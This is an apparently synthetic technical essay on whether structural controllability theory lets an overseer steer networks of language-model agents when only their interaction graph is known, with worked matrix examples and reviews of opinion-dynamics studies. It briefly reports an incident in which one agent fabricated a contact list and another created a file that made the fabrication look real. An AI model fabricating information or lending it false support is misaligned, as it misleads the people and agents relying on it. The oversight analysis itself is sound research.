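# Structural controllability as a basis for overseeing AI agents when only their connections are known

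## The overseer's problem and the control theory it needs

A network is structurally controllable if, for almost any strengths of influence between its members, someone who can act directly on a few of them could bring the whole network to any state. C.-T. Lin introduced the idea in 1974 in control theory, the field of engineering and mathematics that studies how to steer systems with inputs. It is appealing because it can be checked from a diagram of who influences whom, without measuring how strong each influence is. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2016) reviews how network scientists later applied the idea to systems such as cells, power grids and the internet.

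Groups of AI agents raise a similar difficulty. An AI agent here is a language model that repeatedly plans, acts through software tools and takes in the result. The overseer of a group of agents may well have a record of which ones exchange messages, but no measurement of how much those messages change what the agents do. Whether Lin's result gives the overseer anything to rely on is an open question.

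### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

A small software team might consist of three agents, a planner, a coder and a reviewer. The planner breaks a feature request into steps, sends the steps to the coder and sends the acceptance criteria to the reviewer. An overseer (a person, organisation or program that can message some of the agents and wants to keep the whole system within bounds) can write to the planner. The logs record every message with its sender, recipient and time, but they don't show how much the plan changed the code the coder would otherwise have written, or whether the criteria affected the reviewer's verdict. The overseer therefore has to guess how much the agents influence one another.

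Teams like this are still unusual outside programming. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute study for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) found from talks with companies that few deliberately connect agents to one another. Coding was the exception, since commercial coding products already start worker agents for parallel sub-tasks.

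For organisations that do connect agents, Reid and colleagues recommend logging the full execution chain, including each agent's actions, handoffs, state transitions and intermediate outputs. They also recommend a "network interaction graph" that shows overseers how information flows. In what follows, an interaction graph is a diagram with one node per agent and an arrow from j to i when agent i receives what agent j sends. They further suggest logging what each agent inferred from a message along with the message. This comes closer to recording influence, but they warn that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on.

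Even a complete log may not show what caused a failure. The decisive step can be hard to identify, or there may not be one because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Influence can be measured, but doing so takes effort. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's dedicated study of a single planner, executor and critic pipeline, which found that a flawed initial plan was the largest single predictor of failure and that later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. When a system spans several companies, the log is also split between them unless they build a way to join their records.

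So the graph is often the best information an overseer has. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that small changes in the pattern of connections can dramatically change the behaviour of a whole group. In one of their experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles, then answered factual questions from the rewritten text. Small losses at each rewrite added up along the chain, and correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

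Hammond and colleagues therefore want people to monitor whole networks, including the clusters that AI agents form and how central the AI nodes become. But a centrality score only describes a node's position. Determining what an overseer could bring about by writing to that node requires a model of how influence travels.

### A linear model of influence

The standard starting point is a linear equation:

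x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

The joint state of the network at step t, x(t), is a list with one number per agent. For the software team, the number could be an opinion score from −1 to 1 that the agent gives when asked whether the plan is safe to ship. It could also be a degree of commitment, such as the share of the plan that the agent's next action follows. Treating an agent's state as its opinion is an old idea, and Liu and Barabási mention consensus models that do this. A single number leaves out nearly everything in a language model's context, and the choice of number determines what "steering the agents" means.

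A is a square table of weights. The entry in row i and column j is how strongly agent j's current state affects agent i's next state, and a zero means no direct influence. The diagonal entries, or self-weights, are how much of its own current state each agent carries into the next step. B specifies which agents, called driver nodes, receive the overseer's input and how strongly. The overseer's input at step t is u(t). Liu and Barabási write the same model in continuous time, but discrete steps suit agents that take turns, and the tests below have the same form in both versions.

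Suppose the overseer sets the planner's state directly, the planner moves the coder with weight 0.5 and the reviewer with weight 0.25, and all self-weights are zero. Then

- planner(t+1) = u(t)
- coder(t+1) = 0.5 × planner(t)
- reviewer(t+1) = 0.25 × planner(t)

A system is controllable if some choice of inputs can move it from any joint state to any other in finite time. This system is not controllable, because after the first step the coder's score is always twice the reviewer's, whatever the overseer sends. The overseer therefore cannot get both a coder committed to the plan and a reviewer sceptical of it by writing to the planner.

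### Two tests for controllability

Rudolf Kalman's rank test, from the early 1960s, turns this reasoning into a calculation. For a network of N agents, the test uses the columns of B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B. The system is controllable exactly when N of these columns are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. This works because an input given k steps ago has since passed through A k times, so every state the overseer can produce from rest is a combination of these columns, and higher powers of A add no new directions.

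For the team above, in the order planner, coder, reviewer, the columns are (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 0.25) and (0, 0, 0). Only two are independent, and the test requires three.

If the coder also sends its code to the reviewer, with weight 0.4, the third column becomes (0, 0, 0.2) and the team is controllable from the planner alone. Starting from zero, the inputs −7.5, 2 and 0 leave the planner at 0, the coder at 1 and the reviewer at −1, the combination that was unreachable without this connection. The first input is far outside the scale of −1 to 1, but the definition of controllability allows it because it doesn't limit the size of the inputs or the states along the way.

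Another test, called PBH after Popov, Belevitch and Hautus, uses the left eigenvectors of A to find what blocks control. A left eigenvector is a list of coefficients v such that, without input, the combination v·x of the agents' states is only multiplied by a constant at each step. The system is controllable exactly when no left eigenvector has vB = 0. If one did, the inputs would drop out of the equation for v·x and could never affect that combination.

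The PBH test helps show how much controllability can depend on exact weights. Suppose the planner influences both the coder and the reviewer with weight 0.5, and those two message each other, with weight 0.4 in each direction. The difference between their scores is multiplied by −0.4 at each step, and the planner can't affect it, so the team is uncontrollable. Changing one of the two 0.4 weights to 0.41 makes the team controllable.

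An overseer cannot expect to measure precisely how strongly one language model persuades another, or that the measurement will stay accurate. Imprecise values are a problem for tests of exact controllability in general. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* (2026) notes that arbitrarily small changes to the entries can change the result, so checking exact controllability requires knowing them with infinite precision. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) calls such certificates fragile because an estimation error or a chance cancellation can overturn them. Liu and Barabási add that the rank calculation is also very sensitive to rounding in large networks.

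Lin avoided this problem by keeping only the zero-nonzero pattern, meaning which weights are zero and which are not. A pattern is structurally controllable if at least one choice of the nonzero weights makes the system controllable, and in that case almost all choices do.

### The argument under examination

An overseer who wants to rely on Lin's theorem needs something like the following chain.

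1. The overseer knows the interaction graph.
2. Influence is roughly linear: an agent's next state is close to a weighted sum of its own state, the states of the agents it hears from and the overseer's input.
3. Every recorded link carries a nonzero weight, and every absent link carries none.
4. The weights are generic, which means that they avoid the special values, a set of volume zero, at which cancellations like the one above occur.
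5. Therefore, if the pattern passes Lin's test for the chosen driver nodes, the overseer can steer the whole network from them.
6. Steering of this kind is what oversight needs.

The fifth line follows mathematically from the four before it, at least for the linear model. The other lines are claims about real deployments, and each could be false for a different reason.

The overseer needs to know the current graph, and one drawn from last month's logs may be out of date. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer's update could inadvertently connect or disconnect a vast number of downstream agents, and that agents may come to favour other AI systems as partners.

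Assuming linearity is reasonable near an equilibrium, where, as Liu and Barabási explain, the linear approximation can be used to determine whether the underlying nonlinear system is controllable. But an overseer will mostly want to intervene when a team has entered an unusual state, where the approximation is least justified.

Premise 3 is probably harder to meet than it seems. A recipient may ignore a message, which leaves an arrow in the graph with a weight of zero. Agents can also affect each other through channels that a graph may miss. This happened in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 made up a 93-person contact list. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with a matching name in the shared file system, and every agent that found it treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents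 spent four days looking for the list. Reid and colleagues stress that the file system carried the belief from agent to agent without any message. They define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including shared files, so the arrows exist by their definition, but a graph built from message logs would miss them.

Weights that violate genericity form a set of volume zero, so they are unlikely to arise by chance, but they could arise from how the agents are built. *Sparsity in control problems* warns that repeated weights and symmetries can make a network uncontrollable even when the same pattern of connections would be controllable with unequal weights. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, which could produce such repetition and symmetry.

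The last premise may matter most, though it gets the least attention. Controllability requires that the overseer be able to reach every joint state, including many that no overseer would want. Keeping a team within bounds could require much less. In the first version of the software team, for example, the overseer can still move the coder and the reviewer up and down together. Oversight also involves more than controllability. Reid and colleagues describe it as keeping agent activity visible so that the people responsible can interpret it and intervene, and controllability concerns only the ability to intervene.

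### What researchers have studied so far

Nobody seems to have applied structural controllability to a network of language-model agents. Five preprint searches on 6 December 2026 found no such study, though they could have missed one published elsewhere. Existing work addresses either how to control single models or how to connect agents.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful treatment of control over a single model. It treats a conversation as a control process in which the prompt is the input, the model's reply is the state, and some score of the reply, such as its formality, is the output. Without assuming linearity, it uses sampled replies to estimate, with a stated probability of error, which scores a user can reach from any starting prompt. Current language and image models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks, and the results varied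 a good deal between models and tasks. It may therefore be wrong to assume that an overseer can at least set the state of the driver nodes.

The sampling method is hard to extend to teams because it needs at least as many samples as there are outcomes to tell apart. That is manageable for one agent with ten outcomes, but six such agents have a million joint outcomes. A test that needed only the graph would be very useful for a team like that.

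Earlier work on single models relied on stronger assumptions. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reviews some of it, including a 2023 controllability proof by Soatto and colleagues. Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026), in *When control meets large language models*, survey the wider exchange between control theory and language-model research. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, remark that this survey omits network problems. Du and Chan's own scheme includes a network, but the language model supervises it by adjusting the settings of an engineered control system and is not one of the nodes to be steered. *The CASE Framework* (2026) finds the same gap in control-theoretic work on language-model agents, which studies a single agent's loop and does not explain what happens when controlled agents interact.

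Research on agent teams also studies the graph of connections, but with a different goal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, model a team as a directed graph and report that task performance varies by up to 10% with the graph's shape. They aim to find the graph that gives the best performance. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026), a program chooses which agents to pair in each round and so influences whether they reach consensus. This is closer to steering, but it works by rewiring the graph, whereas Lin's theorem holds the graph fixed and concerns inputs to chosen nodes.

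Shared vocabulary makes the two literatures look closer than they are. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), "controllable" means that an experimenter can prescribe how each agent revises its beliefs, which is unrelated to Kalman's sense. In current control theory, "multi-agent" often refers to systems like those in *On Leader Selection for Strong Structural Controllability in Matrix-Weighted Networks* (2026), where a few leaders receive outside inputs and the followers update by consensus. In that paper, only the zero-nonzero pattern of the interactions is known, as it is for an overseer. But unlike language models, its agents obey the linear equation by definition.

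## What the pattern of connections alone can establish

For a team that does obey the linear equation, the step from a known graph to a steerable team rests on a theorem that Lin proved in 1974. Lin considered systems with a single input and treated each entry of A and B as either a permanent zero or a free number, independent of all the others. According to the theorem, a pattern is structurally controllable exactly when

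- a path of arrows leads from the input to every agent, and
- no set of agents is a dilation, meaning a set with fewer distinct sources of influence than members.

A source is anything with an arrow to an agent in the set. It can be the overseer's input or an agent inside or outside the set. An agent with a self-weight is one of its own sources.

Ramos, Aguiar and Pequito (2020), in *Structural Systems Theory*, credit Shields and Pearson with extending the theorem to several inputs in 1976. Shields and Pearson used matrix algebra, and Mayeda (1981), in *On structural controllability theorem*, gave a simpler proof based on graphs. With several inputs, the two conditions stay the same, except that a path may start from any input and each independent input counts as a separate source.

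### Why each condition is necessary

An overseer can control a reviewer only if a path leads from the overseer to the reviewer, because otherwise nothing the overseer sends can affect the reviewer. Peruzzo, Baggio and Ticozzi (2025) prove this in *Obtaining Structural Network Controllability with Higher-Order Local Dynamics* by sorting the nodes into those that the inputs can reach and those that they can't. No arrow runs from a reachable node to an unreachable one, since the unreachable node would then be reachable. The rows for the unreachable nodes are therefore zero in B, AB, A²B and so on, so Kalman's test fails for any weights.

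Dilations are less obvious, because every agent in a dilation may respond to the overseer. If three agents have only two sources between them, each agent's next state is a weighted sum of the same two numbers, and three such sums always satisfy some fixed linear relation. The agents' states therefore satisfy that relation from the first step onwards, whatever the overseer sends. In the original software team, the coder and the reviewer had only the planner as a source, so their scores would have kept a fixed ratio whatever the weights, though the weights determined its value.

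### Why the two conditions are enough

Hall's marriage theorem, a 1935 result about pairing, implies that each agent in a network with no dilation can be assigned a different source. Tracing the assigned sources backwards from any agent leads either to an input or back to that agent. The assignment therefore divides the agents into chains that start at an input, which control theorists call stems, and closed loops, including self-weights, which are loops of length one.

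To show that some choice of weights works, we can set every weight outside these stems and loops to zero, except for one link into each loop. The path condition guarantees that enough such links exist to connect every loop to an input. Lin called this shape a cactus. The overseer can control a stem because successive inputs move along it one agent at a time, so each agent on the stem can hold a different input. In a loop, inputs go round repeatedly. If the loops' weights differ suitably, each loop responds differently to the same history of inputs, so the overseer can set the loops separately by timing the inputs.

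The construction also shows how much control the overseer has when a pattern fails the test. If the inputs can reach every agent, Peruzzo and colleagues' version of the theorem gives the number of independent directions in which the overseer can move the network, for almost all weights. This number equals the largest number of agents that stems and loops can cover without overlapping. In the original software team, a stem can run from the planner to the coder or the reviewer, but not both, so it covers two of the three agents. This matches the two independent columns in Kalman's test.

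### From one choice of weights to almost all

The cactus construction yields one choice of weights that makes the system controllable, with many of them set to zero. An overseer needs to know whether the system is controllable with its actual weights, which are probably very different. A four-step argument connects the two cases.

1. With one input, the columns B, AB, up to Aᴺ⁻¹B form a square table. The columns are independent exactly when the determinant of the table is nonzero.
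2. Every entry in the table is a sum of products of weights. The determinant is therefore a polynomial in the weights.
3. If even one choice of weights makes the system controllable, the polynomial is nonzero there, so it is not zero everywhere.
4. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of volume zero.

For a polynomial in one unknown, the last step holds because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, and d points on a line have no length. With two unknowns, p and q, fixing the value of p leaves a polynomial in q. This has finitely many roots unless all its coefficients are zero, which can happen for only finitely many values of p. The points where the original polynomial is zero therefore form at most curves in the plane of p and q, and curves have no area. Adding the other weights one at a time extends the argument to any number of them.

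With several inputs, the table has more columns than rows, and the system is controllable if some N of its columns have a nonzero determinant. Control fails only if all of these determinants are zero, so the weights that make the system uncontrollable again have volume zero if at least one determinant, as a polynomial in the weights, is not zero everywhere.

An earlier example illustrates such an exceptional set. The planner influenced the coder with weight c1 and the reviewer with weight c2. The coder also influenced the reviewer with weight m1, and the reviewer influenced the coder with weight m2, through the messages they sent each other. The determinant is m1·c1² − m2·c2², which Liu and Barabási give for the same graph. With the original weights, the two terms are equal, so the determinant is zero.

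A pattern is thus controllable for almost all weights or for none. A remark by Ramos and colleagues implies a quick way to check which, by drawing the free weights at random from a continuous distribution and running Kalman's test once. Apart from rounding error, the result will be correct for the pattern with probability one.

For a linear team, the graph gives stronger evidence that an overseer lacks control than that it has control. If the pattern passes, the actual weights could still lie in the exceptional set. If it fails, the determinant is zero for every choice of weights, including those that give some recorded links no influence. A negative result therefore holds even if recipients ignore some messages, and only links missing from the graph could invalidate it.

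A positive result also depends on the weights being independent of one another. Liu and Barabási call this a very strong assumption and note that it fails in networks whose weights are all equal. *A Graphical Characterization of Structurally Controllable Linear Systems with Dependent Parameters* (2017) addresses patterns with tied weights, which matter for teams of agents built from copies of one model.

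### The planner, coder and reviewer with self-weights

The original software team had no self-weights, so each agent's state depended only on the latest message. An agent that keeps its earlier code or verdict in its context will probably carry some of its state forward. Let the planner's self-weight be s0, the coder's s1 and the reviewer's s2. The planner influences the coder with weight c1 and the reviewer with weight c2, and the overseer still writes only to the planner:

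- planner(t+1) = s0 × planner(t) + u(t)
- coder(t+1) = c1 × planner(t) + s1 × coder(t)
- reviewer(t+1) = c2 × planner(t) + s2 × reviewer(t)

In the order planner, coder, reviewer, the three columns for Kalman's test are

- B = (1, 0, 0)
- AB = (s0, c1, c2)
- A²B = (s0², c1(s0 + s1), c2(s0 + s2))

Since B is zero below its first entry, the determinant reduces to c1·c2(s0 + s2) − c2·c1(s0 + s1). The terms with s0 cancel, leaving

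determinant = c1·c2·(s2 − s1)

The planner's self-weight does not appear in the determinant because the overseer can compensate for it in the next input. If the coder and the reviewer have no self-weights, the determinant is zero for any c1 and c2, and the two agents form a dilation. If their self-weights are free, the planner and the two agents themselves all count as sources, so there is no dilation and the pattern passes Lin's test. With nonzero c1 and c2, control then fails exactly when s1 = s2.

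Different self-weights help because the coder and the reviewer then lose old messages at different rates. Suppose c1 = 0.5 and c2 = 0.25 as before, with s0 = 0, s1 = 0.8 and s2 = 0.4. To bring the coder from zero to 1 and the reviewer from zero to −1, the overseer sends 15, then −10, then 0.

| Step | Planner | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −10 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

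At step 3 the coder keeps 6 of its 7.5 and the reviewer keeps 1.5 of its 3.75. The planner's −10 then subtracts 5 from the coder and 2.5 from the reviewer, which leaves the coder at 1 and the reviewer at −1. The inputs are again far outside the scale from −1 to 1, and they grow without limit as the two self-weights approach each other.

When s1 and s2 are equal, timing no longer helps. Dividing the coder's score by c1 and the reviewer's by c2 gives two values that the planner's messages change by the same amount. No input can affect the difference between these values, which is only multiplied by the common self-weight at each step.

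Only one of these two agents needs a self-weight. Peruzzo and colleagues use the same three-node network as an illustration and make it controllable by giving one of the two followers its own internal dynamics. If only the reviewer has a self-weight, the determinant is c1·c2·s2. This is nonzero for all nonzero weights, so the network has strong structural controllability, a stricter guarantee that allows no exceptional weights. Giving the coder a self-weight as well weakens the guarantee, because the network is uncontrollable when s1 = s2.

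Peruzzo and colleagues also note that, more generally, if all the nodes in a network have the same self-weight, the rank in Kalman's test is the same as if they had none. In this example, two copies of one model in similar roles could well have nearly equal s1 and s2.

### Finding the fewest inputs

So far, this section has treated the agents that the overseer writes to as fixed. An overseer who can choose them will want to know how few inputs are enough. Testing every possible set of agents becomes impractical as teams grow, because a team of 30 has over a billion possible sets.

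Liu, Slotine and Barabási, in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011), showed how to avoid this search. They used a matching, which is a set of arrows in which no two share a start and no two share an end. One agent may be the end of one chosen arrow and the start of another. A maximum matching contains as many arrows as possible. Any agent at the end of a chosen arrow has a source of its own, and each of the remaining agents needs an input of its own. The smallest number of independent inputs is therefore

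N − (number of arrows in a maximum matching)

or one, if the matching already covers every agent.

To find the matching, we list every agent twice, once as a sender and once as a receiver, and draw a line from sender to receiver for each arrow. We then choose as many lines as possible without using any name in either list twice. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, a standard method for this problem, takes a number of steps that grows at most in proportion to the number of arrows times the square root of the number of agents.

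Consider four agents without self-weights. The planner writes to the coder and the reviewer, and the coder sends its code to a tester. There are three arrows:

- planner → coder
- planner → reviewer
- coder → tester

The arrows planner → coder and planner → reviewer both start at the planner, so a matching can include only one of them. Either can be combined with coder → tester, which gives two maximum matchings of two arrows each. Subtracting the two matched arrows from the four agents leaves two inputs. If the matching includes planner → coder, no matched arrow points to the planner or the reviewer, so the overseer must write to both. If it includes planner → reviewer instead, the overseer must write to the planner and the coder. Both options need two inputs, but an organisation may find one much easier to arrange.

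Suppose the tester now also reports its results to the reviewer, and the current matching is planner → reviewer and coder → tester. The new arrow, tester → reviewer, can't join this matching because the reviewer already has a source. But if the planner switches from the reviewer to the coder, which has no source, the tester can become the reviewer's source. The matching then has three arrows: planner → coder, coder → tester and tester → reviewer. Only the planner lacks a source, so one input is now enough.

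The determinant confirms the result. The planner influences the coder with weight c1, the coder influences the tester with weight k, and the tester influences the reviewer with weight m. For an overseer who writes only to the planner, the determinant is c1³·k²·m, up to a sign that depends on the order of the agents. The planner's direct influence on the reviewer doesn't appear in it.

Liu and colleagues classify links by the effect of losing them. A link is critical if losing it raises the number of inputs needed, redundant if it belongs to no maximum matching, and ordinary if it belongs to some maximum matchings but not all. In the enlarged team, the planner's link to the reviewer is redundant and the other three are critical. The overseer can therefore use a single input only while three agents each keep responding to the one before. If the reviewer stops reading test reports, the overseer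 needs two inputs again.

The count is of independent inputs, and the number of driver nodes may be higher. Suppose the team adds a documenter that has a self-weight but receives nothing from the others. The matching treats the self-weight as the documenter's source, so it calls for no extra input. The overseer must still write to the documenter, because no path leads there from the planner. Sending it the same input as the planner is enough for almost all weights. Liu and Barabási describe a five-node network of this kind, in which two independent signals are enough but must enter at three nodes.

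Teams with one planner and many parallel workers need many inputs. If a planner writes to ten workers and no agent has a self-weight, a matching can include only one of the ten arrows, so the overseer needs ten inputs for eleven agents. Having every worker report back to the planner reduces this only to nine, because the planner can still be the source for only one worker. This result matters because commercial coding products create worker agents in roughly this arrangement, but it depends heavily on the absence of self-weights.

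### What the method found in real networks

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 37 real networks and found that between 1.3% and 96.5% of nodes needed their own input, depending on the network. They also shuffled the links in two ways. One kept each node's number of incoming and outgoing links and changed only which nodes they connected. The other kept only the total numbers of nodes and links.

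| Network | Nodes | Links | Share needing an input | Same links per node, shuffled | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast gene regulation | 4,441 | 12,873 | 96.5% | 96.5% | 8.3% |
| Little Rock food web | 183 | 2,494 | 54.1% | 20.0% | 0.5% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 5,855 | 32.5% | 28.7% | 39.6% |
| Neurons of a roundworm | 297 | 2,345 | 16.5% | 9.8% | 0.3% |
| Trust among prison inmates | 67 | 182 | 13.4% | 14.4% | 10.3% |
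| Trust among Slashdot users | 82,168 | 948,464 | 4.5% | 27.8% | 0.002% |
| Manufacturing company | 77 | 2,228 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Gene regulatory networks needed inputs at about 80% of their nodes, although the researchers had thought they might need few because gene regulation exists to control a cell. In the manufacturing company, one person out of 77 was enough to control the network, although the researchers had expected social networks to be hard to control. The company's network has about 29 links per person, compared with about three per gene in the yeast network.

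Liu and colleagues concluded from the shuffling that the number of inputs depends mainly on how many incoming and outgoing links each node has, and much less on where those links lead. The counts they compared differ by several orders of magnitude, and the conclusion holds well for most of the networks, but it can be quite wrong for a single one. Shuffling raised the share about sixfold in the Slashdot network and cut it by more than half in the food web. An overseer with a complete graph should therefore run the matching rather than estimate the answer from link counts.

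Denser networks need far fewer inputs. In random networks with many links, the share of nodes needing an input is roughly e^(−k/2), where k is the average number of links per node, counting both incoming and outgoing links. At k = 10, this is about 0.7%. Networks whose nodes differ greatly in their number of links need more inputs than networks whose nodes have similar numbers.

The nodes that need inputs tend not to be hubs. A node with many incoming links can usually be assigned a source of its own, while nodes with few incoming links often depend on the same source. Centrality scores, which Hammond and colleagues want overseers to monitor, may therefore be a poor guide to where an overseer should add inputs.

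Liu and colleagues also found that most of the networks had few or no critical links. Most links were ordinary, so losing one would rule out some choices of driver nodes without raising the number of inputs needed. Duplicating the critical links would be enough to protect a network against the loss of any one link. The four-agent team is more fragile than these networks because three of its four links are critical.

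None of these figures should be applied directly to AI agents. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected to the original analysis because such counts depend on how the model treats self-weights. The determinant c1·c2·(s2 − s1) shows how large that effect can be even in a team of three.

### When agents influence one another in groups

Lin's theorem assumes that the influences on a node add together. A reviewer who approves a release only when the coder's summary and the tester's report agree doesn't fit this assumption, because the effect of one message depends on the other. *Structural Controllability of Large-Scale Hypergraphs* extends the theorem to such cases. A hypergraph is a graph whose links can join more than two nodes, and here each link runs from a group of senders to one or more recipients. The equations multiply the senders' states together.

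The same two conditions apply, but group links change what each one requires. An input reaches a recipient through a group link only after it has reached every sender in the group, so the path condition is harder to meet. Dilations become rarer because the test now counts the distinct group links into a set of agents, and a few senders can form many groups (four can form 15). As before, a pattern that meets both conditions is controllable for almost all weights.

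Matching is less reliable in this setting because it detects dilations but not the stricter failures of reachability, so it gives only a lower limit on the number of driver nodes. In one set of tests, on hypergraphs with 20 nodes, 20 links and six nodes per link, matching gave an average of 2.8 driver nodes, while an exhaustive search found that 8.8 were necessary. A faster method, which starts with the matching and keeps adding the node that makes the most others reachable, selected 11.8. That method can handle hypergraphs with 20,000 nodes, but an overseer who used it on the test hypergraphs would write to about three more agents than necessary.

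To guarantee full controllability, the extension also requires that the highest-degree terms in the equations multiply an odd number of states. In the reviewer example, the coder's summary and the tester's report make a product of two, which doesn't change when both change sign, so the overseer can't reverse its effect by reversing both messages. If products of two are the highest-degree terms, passing the test guarantees only that the states reachable from zero fill some region, which may not include the state the overseer wants.

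## Whether language-model agents influence one another in a nearly linear way

Lin's theorem applies to a team only if each agent's next state is close to a weighted sum of its own current state and the states of the agents it receives messages from. Nobody designed language models to combine messages this way. But social scientists have long used weighted sums to describe how people in groups change their minds, and in 2026 several research groups fitted the same equations to conversations between language-model agents.

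### The DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models

In the statistician Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, each agent's next opinion is a weighted average of its own opinion and the opinions it hears. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1. Suppose a coder gives weight 0.6 to its own view and 0.4 to the planner's. If the coder is at −0.5 and the planner is at 1, the coder moves to 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.1. For the whole group, x(t+1) = W x(t), where W is the matrix of weights. This is the linear equation without an overseer.

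A DeGroot group always ends in agreement if every agent can influence every other through some path of arrows and at least one agent keeps part of its own opinion. The final opinion is a weighted average of the starting opinions, with central agents counting for more. Disagreement eventually shrinks by about the same factor each round. That factor is the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of W, which is usually smaller in well-connected groups.

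Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added a permanent pull towards each agent's starting opinion in 1990. In their model, a coder might follow the rule

coder(t+1) = 0.5 × coder(t) + 0.3 × planner(t) + 0.2 × coder(0)

The Friedkin–Johnsen model keeps pulling each agent towards its initial opinion, so the group usually keeps some disagreement. A further variant adds a bias term that pulls every agent towards one shared opinion, regardless of where the agent started.

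Neither pull changes during the conversation, so both fit into a list of constants, c. With an overseer, the equation becomes

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c

The constants c do not affect controllability, because they cancel when we subtract the path the team would follow without the overseer's inputs from the path it follows with them, starting from the same state. The difference, d(t), obeys the original linear equation, d(t+1) = A d(t) + B u(t). An overseer who can produce any difference can therefore reach any state.

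Lin's theorem also allows negative weights and weights that don't sum to 1, so an experiment can refute the DeGroot model without refuting the linear premise.

### A comparison of eight models

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested which parts of these models help predict what language-model agents do. They placed 30 agents on random graphs and had them post about climate change, vaccines or gun control. All agents in a run used the same small open-weight model (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 3). Each agent received a starting stance between complete opposition and complete support. Before each post, it read up to ten posts from its neighbours and wrote a private justification. A separate program then scored the post as its similarity to a text supporting the claim minus its similarity to a text denying it.

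They fitted eight models to the scores. Four were the DeGroot and Friedkin–Johnsen models, each with and without homophily, meaning extra weight on like-minded neighbours. Two others added the bias term to the Friedkin–Johnsen versions, and the last two had no influence between agents. For each combination of language model and topic, they used 24 conversations to fit the parameters and eight others to test the predictions.

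The bias term improved the predictions far more than anything else. It reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama and by 56% to 66% for Qwen. For Gemma, it reduced the error by about 85% on vaccines but only 14% on climate, where predictions of the spread of opinions became slightly worse. Starting opinions and homophily hardly mattered. A run with 60 Llama agents discussing vaccines gave much the same result.

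The largest improvement in prediction came from the bias term, which is a constant and so does not affect whether an overseer can steer the agents. That depends on the weights in A, which Probine and colleagues estimated with all the terms included. In the table, the neighbour weight is the total for all of an agent's neighbours, so a single link has only a fraction of that weight. The last column, calculated from the fitted weights, shows how far an agent's opinion eventually moves on the scale from −1 to 1 if all its neighbours switch from −1 to 1 and stay there.

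| Model | Topic | Self-weight | Neighbour weight | Bias weight | Eventual shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Climate | 0.61 | 0.081 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 | Gun control | 0.66 | 0.165 | 0.17 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 3 | Vaccines | 0.60 | 0.016 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 | Climate | 0.65 | 0.018 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 | Gun control | 0.67 | 0.004 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 | Vaccines | 0.67 | 0.036 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
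| Qwen3 | Climate | 0.70 | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 | Gun control | 0.68 | 0.051 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 | Vaccines | 0.61 | 0.172 | 0.22 | 0.88 |

Neighbours could move the Gemma agents a long way on gun control but barely at all on vaccines. An overseer who measured the weights on one topic would therefore learn little about the weights on another.

Some of the weights are so small that we can hardly tell whether the link has any effect. For Llama on vaccines, the model with starting opinions and bias but no influence between agents had an error of 0.190, against 0.194 for the Friedkin–Johnsen model with bias. Probine and colleagues point out that the best-fitting parameters include some influence from neighbours. But Lin's theorem requires every recorded link to have a nonzero weight, and data like these can't establish that for an individual link.

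The self-weights also need to be interpreted with care. Probine and colleagues attribute their size to the chosen time step, since an agent keeps more of its opinion over a short step than over a long one. An agent that posted nothing during a step kept its previous score, which would raise its fitted self-weight even if it had no memory of its earlier opinion.

In the main comparison, all of an agent's neighbours had equal influence. Probine and colleagues also tried a separate weight for every link, using two fixed graphs. The error on new conversations fell from 0.207 to 0.192 for Gemma on vaccines but rose from 0.249 to 0.310 for Llama on climate. So the graph and a few shared numbers predicted opinions about as well as individually fitted links. This result is useful to an overseer who has only the graph, but it counts against the premise that weights are generic, because weights that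 agents share are not independent of one another.

Probine and colleagues note that they had only eight test conversations per case, that the graphs were synthetic, and that the prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their assigned stance, which may have changed the balance between bias and social influence. The scores also agreed only moderately with the researchers' own ratings of 100 posts and were noisier for sceptical posts, so some of the apparent bias could come from the scoring program.

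### Why other experiments reached different results

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that the Friedkin–Johnsen model fits agents' discussions well without a separate bias term. Their groups had four to eight agents, arranged as a star or with everyone connected, and one agent defended a wrong answer. The agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and reported a probability for each option. Across six language models, the fitted equations explained 85% to 98% of the variation in these probabilities. When Abedini and colleagues fitted the equations only to the rounds up to the seventh and predicted the last three, the equations explained 77% to 97%. They use the Friedkin–Johnsen model mainly to study how one stubborn agent can dominate a group.

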